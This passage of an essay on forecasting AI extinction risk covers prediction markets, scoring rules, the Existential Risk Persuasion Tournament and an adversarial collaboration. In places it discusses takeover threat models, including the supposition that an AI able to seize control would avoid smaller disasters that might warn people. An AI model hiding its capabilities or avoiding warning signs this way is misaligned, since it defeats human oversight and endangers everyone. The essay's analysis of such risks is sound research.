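The factors were the chances that weakly general AI arrives by the start of 2027, that superintelligence follows within three years, that the transition goes badly, that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people, and that nobody survives such a catastrophe. Their product covers only AI and this decade, yet it is more than twice the probability given for extinction from all causes over the whole century. The creator thought the true product was even higher, because the steps are correlated. But the questions don't fit together exactly, so the comparison is only a rough sign of inconsistency.

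### Loans, play money and making a point

Manifold has at times lent traders back part of their stakes, so that long-run bets don't tie up all their mana. If the site lends back a share L of the stake without interest, a No buyer breaks even when

1 − p = 1 / (L + (1 − L)(1 + r)^T).

With a 5% return elsewhere, the thresholds become:

| Years until the deadline | Lowest Yes price worth betting against, no loan | With 90% of the stake lent back |
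|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 39% | 6% |
| 34 | 81% | 30% |

Loans make the price a better guide to what traders believe on most long-run questions, but in extinction markets they remove the main obstacle to No buyers pushing the price towards zero, however likely extinction is. The effect depends on the site's rules. One trader calculated that daily loans would return about 91% of a stake within two months, and another replied that Manifold now capped such borrowing.

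Play money makes r hard to estimate. Idle mana earns nothing, so a trader who makes nothing on other markets should buy No with a four-year deadline at any price, but a skilled trader who makes 20% a year elsewhere should buy it only if Yes costs more than 52%.

No single rate of return explains the prices from early 2025. If traders had kept buying No until it stopped being profitable, the 5% price for 2030 would imply that they could earn about 1% a year elsewhere, and the price for 2100 would imply about 0.2%. It is more likely that few traders did this calculation, and that prices mostly depended on who noticed each market and how much mana they would spend to express a view.

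Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible …* is an extreme case, since almost every answer can pay out only after everyone is dead. OpenAI's price was 24% when the market had eight traders, and 48% when it had nine traders and about 50 more mana of trading. A bet there costs very little and lets someone say publicly which company worries them. Participants often call such markets polls weighted by mana, which seems accurate. They reflect the opinions of people who have mana and care enough to spend it, which may differ a lot from those of good forecasters.

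### Betting on smaller disasters

Traders can collect on an AI disaster that kills a thousand people, so one proposed solution is to open markets on disasters of increasing size and extrapolate from their prices to the probability of extinction. The extrapolation assumes that death tolls from AI disasters follow a power law, as those from wars and pandemics roughly do. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a given toll falls by a constant factor each time the toll grows tenfold.

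Suppose traders give a 50% chance to an AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths and 5% to one with at least a million. The chance falls by a factor of 10 as the toll rises by a factor of 1,000. Extinction would mean eight billion deaths, which is 8,000 times a million, so if the same power law holds, the chance falls by another factor of 20, to 0.25%. But if the price for a million deaths were 10%, the same method would give 1.2% for extinction. Doubling one price makes the final estimate about five times as high, so the method needs accurate prices.

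The actual prices are poor. In early 2025, one such series gave a 55% chance to an AI disaster killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance to one killing at least 10,000. Most of its markets had fewer than 15 traders, and its creator hadn't decided whether to count a plague that a laboratory designed with AI. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 …*, which concerns a million deaths, had eight traders and implied a 78% chance that this would happen by 2100.

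Better prices would not show whether the curve continues to extinction. Seven traders gave a 5% chance on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans …*. Yudkowsky commented there that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. Traders can be paid only if half a billion people die and Manifold keeps working, which he thought unlikely. A pandemic can kill a thousand people or a million by the same mechanism, but an AI capable of taking over would have reason to avoid any smaller disaster that might warn people. If Yudkowsky is right, a low price for medium-sized disasters is not reassuring about extinction. Markets like these are useful for learning about accidents and misuse, but extrapolating from them to extinction means assuming away the AI takeover that extinction markets are about.

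### Betting on later opinions

Another fix is to bet on what experts will say. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI …* depends on the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which researchers divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, assuming it will exist. The market resolves Yes if the median for the worst category is above 5%. The price was 64% with 29 traders, and later 69% with 49.

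The market avoids both problems with extinction bets, because the winners will be alive and the wait is short. However, the experts get no reward for accuracy, and the threshold hides most changes in their views. For example, a rise in the median from 5% to 6% would produce a Yes, but a rise from 1% to 5% would not. One trader pointed out that the median was exactly 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from about 14% to 9%. The trader thought that people write 5% to mean "small but non-negligible". The trader also noted that the market's description overlooks the 2023 survey. If that counts as the "next" survey, the answer is already No.

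A market can also close now and reopen after the uncertainty has passed. Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to …* took bets for a short period on explanations such as "Superintelligent AI is not developed by 2060". The creator then annulled all the answers and returned the 56 traders' mana. If humanity survives until 2060, the creator or another moderator plans to restore the bets as they stood and have experts grade each explanation from 0 to 100.

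This frees the mana in the meantime. The question assumes survival, so there will be somebody to pay, but it can't measure how likely survival is. The incentive is also weak. Discounted at 5% a year, a payment 34 years away is worth 19 cents on the dollar, and the trader must also expect Manifold to exist and somebody to remember the promise. One participant complained that the format had almost no consequences for bad answers. The creator had hoped that a mana-weighted poll would do better than an unweighted one, and afterwards wasn't sure the experiment had generated much insight.

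### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying people as soon as they have made their forecasts. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that forecasters who expect one another to aim for accuracy will converge on the most accurate answer.

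Forecasters could also coordinate on other answers. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always works hard, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer, 500 million is the only stable outcome.

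Under this scheme, a forecaster has a reason to ignore private information that the other group lacks. Large groups reduce this problem, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. The organisers also need to keep group membership secret so that friends in different groups can't agree on their answers in advance.

In the first of two experiments, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about the end of June 2021, on topics such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers promised one group prizes for the best Brier scores and another group prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group had a prize draw that did not depend on accuracy.

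On the main measure, where lower is better, the median forecaster scored −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the draw. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). This is good evidence that people will work for such a prize. But anyone would expect a skilled panel to be close to the truth about next month's oil price, while people dispute whether a panel would be close to the truth about AI and extinction.

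The second experiment used questions whose answers nobody can observe. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both gave first place to a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order.

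Nobody can check most of those estimates, but the teams also forecast total deaths without a change in policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These misses suggest that two groups can agree because they share a blind spot, though they don't refute the ranking of policies. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at 15%.

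The main objection is that the method rewards forecasters for agreeing with the other group. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe but expects the other group's median to be 1%. The forecaster does best by answering 1%, even if 20% is the better estimate. Karger and colleagues reply that groups with excellent records shouldn't have predictable biases. However, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave Carlsmith's argument a 1% chance, while Samotsvety's forecasters, who also had good records, gave AI takeover a 25% chance. A contestant scored against the first group should answer very differently from one scored against the second, so the organisers' choice of panel influences the result.

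Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends the method for long-range risks but acknowledges that it may provide useful information only for planning one to five years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute has since used it in a large tournament on such risks.

### Letting a later forecaster settle the question

Reciprocal scoring compares groups that can't see each other's work. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead have people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier answers. After every forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. If it is f, someone who moved the market's probability from a to b receives

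f × ln(b / a) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − b) / (1 − a)).

Someone who raises the probability from 10% to 20% earns 0.13 if the last forecast is 30% and loses 0.08 if it is 5%. The organisers multiply these scores by a stake they choose. The last few people receive a flat fee instead, because so little new evidence arrives after their forecasts that they could sway the result. To have about 50 scored forecasters and ten paid a flat fee, the organisers would give the market a 1-in-60 chance of ending after each forecast.

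The last forecaster knows everything the earlier ones revealed and has further evidence. If enough new evidence arrives between a misleading forecast and the last one, it outweighs the misleading forecast, and honest forecasting earns the most. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this assuming that everyone is rational, starts from the same prior belief, and knows that the others do too. Each forecaster must also receive a piece of evidence that is informative and, given the true answer, independent of everyone else's.

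They also give a limit on how far a person's expectation of the last forecast can differ from that person's honest belief. With k later pieces of evidence, it is

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k.

Here η is the smallest chance that any particular piece of evidence turns up, and δ measures how well the evidence separates Yes from No. If each person receives a hint that is right 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters are enough to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point. If the hints are right only 60% of the time, the guarantee requires 149. Evidence about extinction is probably closer to the 60% case, and several of the smaller markets described above had fewer than ten traders.

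The assumption of a shared prior is even harder to accept, because the dispute over AI risk is largely about priors. The evidence is also not independent when most forecasters have read the same essays.

The design partly addresses the complaint about agreement. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so everyone scores zero. Honest forecasting should score higher than that, but this doesn't help a forecaster who is right about something that later forecasters will never believe.

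Srinivasan and colleagues ran no experiment and called for empirical tests. A simpler version, in which an ordinary market pays out at its own final price, has done about as well in the laboratory as a market that pays according to the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of that version and calls it a bubble without fundamental value. The review discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The market was right 75% of the time and eventually paid out at its final prices because the replications took too long. Traders had expected the real results to settle it, so their accuracy isn't evidence for self-resolving markets.

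*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, a LessWrong post, calls Srinivasan and colleagues' design an improvement because a manipulator doesn't know when the market will end. If 5 of 50 traders are manipulators, there is about a 10% chance that one of them trades last. But the post expresses doubt that the rest will be truthful if they are certain that no real outcome can settle the question. Applied to "Will AI destroy humanity?", the design would work best if evidence builds up gradually, for example about how fast AI improves or how far ahead the leading system is. Later traders would then know more, and earlier ones would have a reason to anticipate them. If AI gives no warning before it takes over, the last forecast will be too low, and the people who were right will score badly against it.

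### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Ordinary tournaments can also reward people for misreporting, even when every question has a clear answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question contest with prizes for the top three. A perfect forecaster who competed honestly against 30 others won a prize 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. A distorted forecast does worse on average, but it differs more from the other forecasts, which helps when only the top three win prizes. The advantage shrinks as the number of questions grows.

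One proposal is a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets. Metaculus now divides its prize money in proportion to squared total scores, so rank no longer affects the prize directly, but gambling can still raise a forecaster's expected winnings. A certain total of 10 gives a square of 100, while an even chance of 0 or 18 gives an average square of 162, even though the average total is only 9.

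A different fault affected the scoring on Good Judgment Open. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open, so a question that resolved early gave the first few days' forecasts far more weight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens at the end of the first two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves No. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports x for two weeks and then zero has an expected score of

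0.1 × (1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²,

which is lowest, and therefore best, at x = 74%. Questions about whether an AI disaster will happen by some date have this shape, since only a Yes can end them early. The remedy is to weight each day by the question's full planned length, as Metaculus already did in 2021. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the fault since the government tournaments, where other teams voted against correcting it. It said that the private platform for its superforecasters used a proper rule.

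Rewarding a low average Brier score also encourages people to skip difficult questions. Someone with an average of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Metaculus adds up scores relative to other forecasters, which removes this reason to skip but can reward people for copying the crowd on questions they know nothing about.

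Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. In 2021, nine of Metaculus's top ten forecasters left comments on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one top-ten forecaster admitted commenting less after realising it was better not to share. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* still describes leaderboards that rank people by their accuracy compared with others in the same challenge. Sempere and Lawsen proposed paying forecasters partly for the accuracy of the group's combined forecast, so that they gain by explaining their reasoning. For this to work, the score has to determine how much forecasters are paid, not just how a fixed prize is split. The organisers then don't know in advance how much they will have to pay, which makes the idea hard to sell to funders.

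## Experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited superforecasters and experts on the dangers facing humanity, and rewarded them for persuading each other. The organisers hoped the two groups' views would converge, but on AI they hardly did. The experts still thought human extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. By mid-2025 the institute could score some of the tournament's short-run forecasts, and the two groups were about equally accurate.

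### Four stages

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Some accounts swap the two numbers.) The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. On questions about AI, "domain experts" means only the 32 AI experts.

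The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing other people's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and both could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that experts and superforecasters argued directly.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris how the tournament rewarded participants. For short-run questions, the institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. It also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful. For the long-run questions about existential risk, participants gave their own belief and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The institute rewarded accuracy only on their predictions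 of the two groups' answers.

Because participants gave both numbers, they could state a dissenting belief and still earn the reward. However, the tournament's best-known results are participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing for being accurate.

### An eightfold gap

A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. These are demanding definitions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades, so it might not count even as a catastrophe. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and all causes were as follows:

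| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The rows on AI and nuclear weapons each give the median forecasts of experts in that field. The all-cause figures are based on forecasts from all the experts and also appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

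Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural hazards such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Geologists and astronomers have long records of such events, so forecasters could start from the same data. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about dangers with no such record.

The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction from AI was 7.9 times as high. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI will ever kill several hundred million people, and comparatively little was about whether such a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone else. Good Judgment's superforecasters diverged from Carlsmith at a similar point, between the first very costly failures and humanity's loss of control.

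Both groups expected AI to become highly capable, but the superforecasters thought it unlikely to transform the economy, let alone destroy humanity. The experts' median date for an advanced system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

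Participants who worried less about AI expected progress to slow, engineers to solve alignment, or governments to keep dangerous systems out of use. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, since an AI would have little reason to hunt down remote communities that posed no threat to it. Those who worried more expected people to keep handing power to AI systems because it would be profitable.

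The argument about remote communities shows how much the definition of extinction matters. If AI took permanent control of the world but left 100,000 people alive in a reserve, the tournament's extinction question would resolve No. If it took control without killing anybody, the catastrophe question would also resolve No. Carlsmith would probably call both outcomes existential catastrophes, so the 0.38% covers only part of the risk that worried him.

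### How little anyone moved

In the first stage, before any discussion, the median forecast probability of extinction by AI was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts' median fell, since the superforecasters' median also fell slightly.

Karger was reluctant to call even this persuasion. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and they weren't, because people had been arguing in teams. News during those months might also have reassured the experts.

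Dropouts are another possible cause. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If six experts put the risk at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 10% and 20%, the median is 6%. If the three most worried then leave, the median falls to 3% although nobody has changed their mind. There is no sign that the experts who left were that much more worried than the rest. Karger thought the final medians were representative because the people who stayed had changed so little, but he accepted that dropouts were a big problem for measuring how far opinions had shifted.

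Whether the gap closed also depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or in percentage points. The experts' estimate was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end. The ratio matters more for a cost-benefit calculation, because a safety programme that would remove a tenth of the risk is worth about eight times as much on the experts' estimate as on the superforecasters'. The gap in percentage points matters more to a government that wants the risk below a fixed level, such as 1%.

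Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offered a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. They argued that the less people risk being proved embarrassingly wrong, the more they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. In support, they reported that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

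This explanation is plausible, but the evidence fits another one equally well. Two people can weigh the evidence carefully and agree about the next two years of AI progress, yet make different long-run forecasts because they disagree about what happens once machines surpass humans.

Karger also found that participants who put a high probability on an AI disaster tended to do the same for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some participants may just be more pessimistic than others. The pattern could also be reasonable, because anyone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly should worry more about all of these dangers, and advanced AI could itself make wars and engineered diseases more likely.

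### The people who predicted others best

The participants who most accurately predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median for extinction by AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median for a catastrophe was 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

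These lower estimates deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers also tend to be good at predicting events. Some evidence links the two skills on short-run questions.

However, the pattern could arise without any skill. People often assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Suppose two people each assume that the superforecasters share their opinion, and one estimates 0.4% and the other 10%. The first will predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, despite knowing no more than the second about AI or other people.

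Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Many superforecasters have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may already have known their colleagues' opinions.

### Complaints from inside the tournament

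Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, 59 by his count. The institute's later total of 172 presumably counts different dates and quantities separately. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

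He also didn't meet anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Other participants left comments on Astral Codex Ten. One thought most of the people who worried about AI had only a superficial knowledge of machine learning, the same complaint McCluskey made about the other side. A biology expert couldn't convince the superforecasters that synthetic biology was dangerous, partly because the rules restricted sharing hazardous information. On AI, the same expert had little to add and "just went with what everyone else was predicting".

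One commenter thought the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster, but wrote "I'm really not". Only about a third of the commenter's group joined the discussion, and one member said that humanity could end only if God decided it. Someone else, who was sceptical of the whole subject, said that answering dozens of questions about disaster felt like taking a poll designed to push people towards an opinion. These anecdotes come from only a few people, but they may help explain why months of discussion changed so little.

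Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, agreed that their quality varied enormously. In one exchange, an expert relied on *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risks to humanity. A superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion, and the two made no progress. Karger said that next time he would ask fewer questions and structure the debates more. But he doubted that poor engagement explained the whole disagreement, since critics can always say that people should have talked for longer. The institute later ran a longer study of AI alone, partly to answer this criticism.

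The background material may have influenced the answers too. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put extinction by AI at 22%, suspected that others saw Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the most alarmist answers that were still respectable, and didn't want to go higher. The list might also have raised the estimates of people who would otherwise have said one in a million.

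### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median forecasts were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

The researchers then gave the same people a list of unlikely events with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them again for the probability of extinction by AI. The median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. This change is far larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

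The new answers weren't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people again chose the lowest probability available. They may have meant only "very unlikely", without a more precise number in mind. Karger mentioned Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would wipe out humanity at perhaps 15%.

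By 2024 the institute had not tested the list on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to working with probabilities, and the experts had usually thought about the subject beforehand, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. But an effect a thousandth as large would still change their answers by a factor of 600. If a list lowered both groups' figures by the same factor, the experts' figure would still be eight times the superforecasters', but 3% and 0.38% would both be poor estimates of the risk.

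### How 38 short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reported that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly third from the bottom in a group of 100.

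Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both assumptions do well on those. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

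Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a set of exams also used in Metaculus' AGI question; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
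|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. To see how strong this evidence is, divide the probability that the experts gave to all four results by the probability that the superforecasters gave. If the results were independent, this would be

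(21.4 × 25 × 43.5 × 8.6) / (9.3 × 7.2 × 20.1 × 2.3) ≈ 65.

The four results were far from independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected and that one surprise raised all the scores. Someone who treated them as independent, and began by thinking the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress, would end up about 98% confident in the experts. If the four results amount to one, the ratio is between 2 and 4, which would justify only 68% to 79% confidence.

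A fifth question had a similar result. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. According to Astral Codex Ten, a leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, so the superforecasters' figure was too low before 2024 began.

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the climate experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but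 less accurate on hydrogen. This helps explain why the overall scores were nearly equal.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

The overall score mixes AI with nuclear weapons, hydrogen and much else, so it does not show that the groups are equally reliable on AI. The four AI results also do not show that the experts' 3% is the better estimate. Forecasts of benchmark scores concern what AI can do, but the risk also depends on whether AI systems will have dangerous goals, how much power people will give them and whether anyone could stop them.

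The institute asked about this more directly in a survey after the tournament. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% if AGI existed by 2070, up from 0.225% for extinction by AI without that assumption. Among the AI experts, it was 6%, up from 2%. Accepting a faster timetable for AI might therefore make superforecasters about four times as worried, but experts who made the same assumption would still be six times as worried as the superforecasters. With the deadline extended to 2200, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. These ratios are rough because only about two dozen AI experts answered and the survey did not define extinction in detail.

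The institute tested whether more accurate forecasters tended to give higher or lower estimates of risk, which would have given readers a reason to move in that direction. It found correlations close to zero for every long-run risk it examined, none statistically significant. With 169 people, however, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a true correlation of 0.1 would be hard to detect. The accuracy scores also covered every subject, including hydrogen, so a good score might not reflect accuracy about AI.

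A larger sample might not help much. In 2024, before most of the answers were known, Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-run forecasts were very similar. Checking those forecasts against what happened would therefore reveal little about which group is right about 2100.

If humanity survives to 2100, that won't settle which group's forecast was better either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI until then and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

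More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to bring AI risk to public attention, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A Yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a No would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. The question depends on one person's judgement, like tailcalled's markets on Manifold, and is again about what AI can do.

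### Whom to trust

The argument for trusting the experts is that they know the subject. If AI is about to break with past trends, people who follow it closely should notice before generalists who are used to expecting little change, and the benchmark results suggest that they did. Karger and colleagues themselves acknowledged in 2022 that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and short-run events that can stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

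One objection is that people choose to study a danger because they already think it serious. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Recruiters wrote to laboratories, university departments and think tanks and advertised on blogs and Twitter, so the experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. Karger acknowledged this, but noted that the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys. Those surveys may have a similar bias, however, if worried researchers are more likely to answer them.

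Forecasting whether AI will wipe out humanity may also require more than knowing how to build AI. To wipe out humanity, AI would have to defeat armies and governments trying to stop it. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of how such a struggle would go, and a forecaster who has spent years on geopolitics might judge it better.

The superforecasters have a record of accuracy and were not chosen for their opinions about extinction. Where good data existed, as with asteroids, they agreed with the specialists. They could make up for any lack of technical knowledge by reading the experts' arguments, and they remained unpersuaded after several months.

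But the superforecasters have no comparable record on questions 80 years away. Several of the arguments McCluskey heard from them, such as that AI was mostly hype, look weak now. Three people turned down Karger's invitation because they considered the risks too far-fetched to be worth their time, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Samotsvety's forecasters, who also have good records, were far more worried than those in the tournament.

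On balance, the 2025 results are a good reason to prefer the experts' view of how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to prefer their view of whether it will cause human extinction. No short-run results support the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk either.

Karger warned against assuming that the truth must lie between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be far too high or far too low. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of extinction by AI at 33% before he saw the results. He felt some obligation to defer to so many qualified people, but McCluskey's account of their arguments did not impress him, and he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. He noted that the experts and the superforecasters had also refused to defer to each other.

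For practical decisions, Karger recommended trying both groups' figures and seeing whether the answer changes. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Other decisions may depend less on that choice. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

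## The search for early signs of long-run AI risk

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 this century, but people who disagree about it might agree on an earlier event that would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from two sides of the debate over AI risk to look for such events. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the two sides hardly changed their views in eight weeks. The answer to one of the best questions the group found would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides by 2030.

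### Eleven on each side

The institute called the project an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The eleven sceptics had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

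Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

To get more engagement than in the tournament, the institute had the two sides argue on a private forum and hold one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

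| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

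At the end, each side could list most of the other's best arguments, which Rosenberg and colleagues treat as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Soares used this argument against Carlsmith's chain of premises, so it isn't minor, although the report quotes only one concerned participant making it.

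### How much an answer is worth

The participants looked for "cruxes", forecasting questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. The institute ranked these questions by how much their answers would change the estimate on average.

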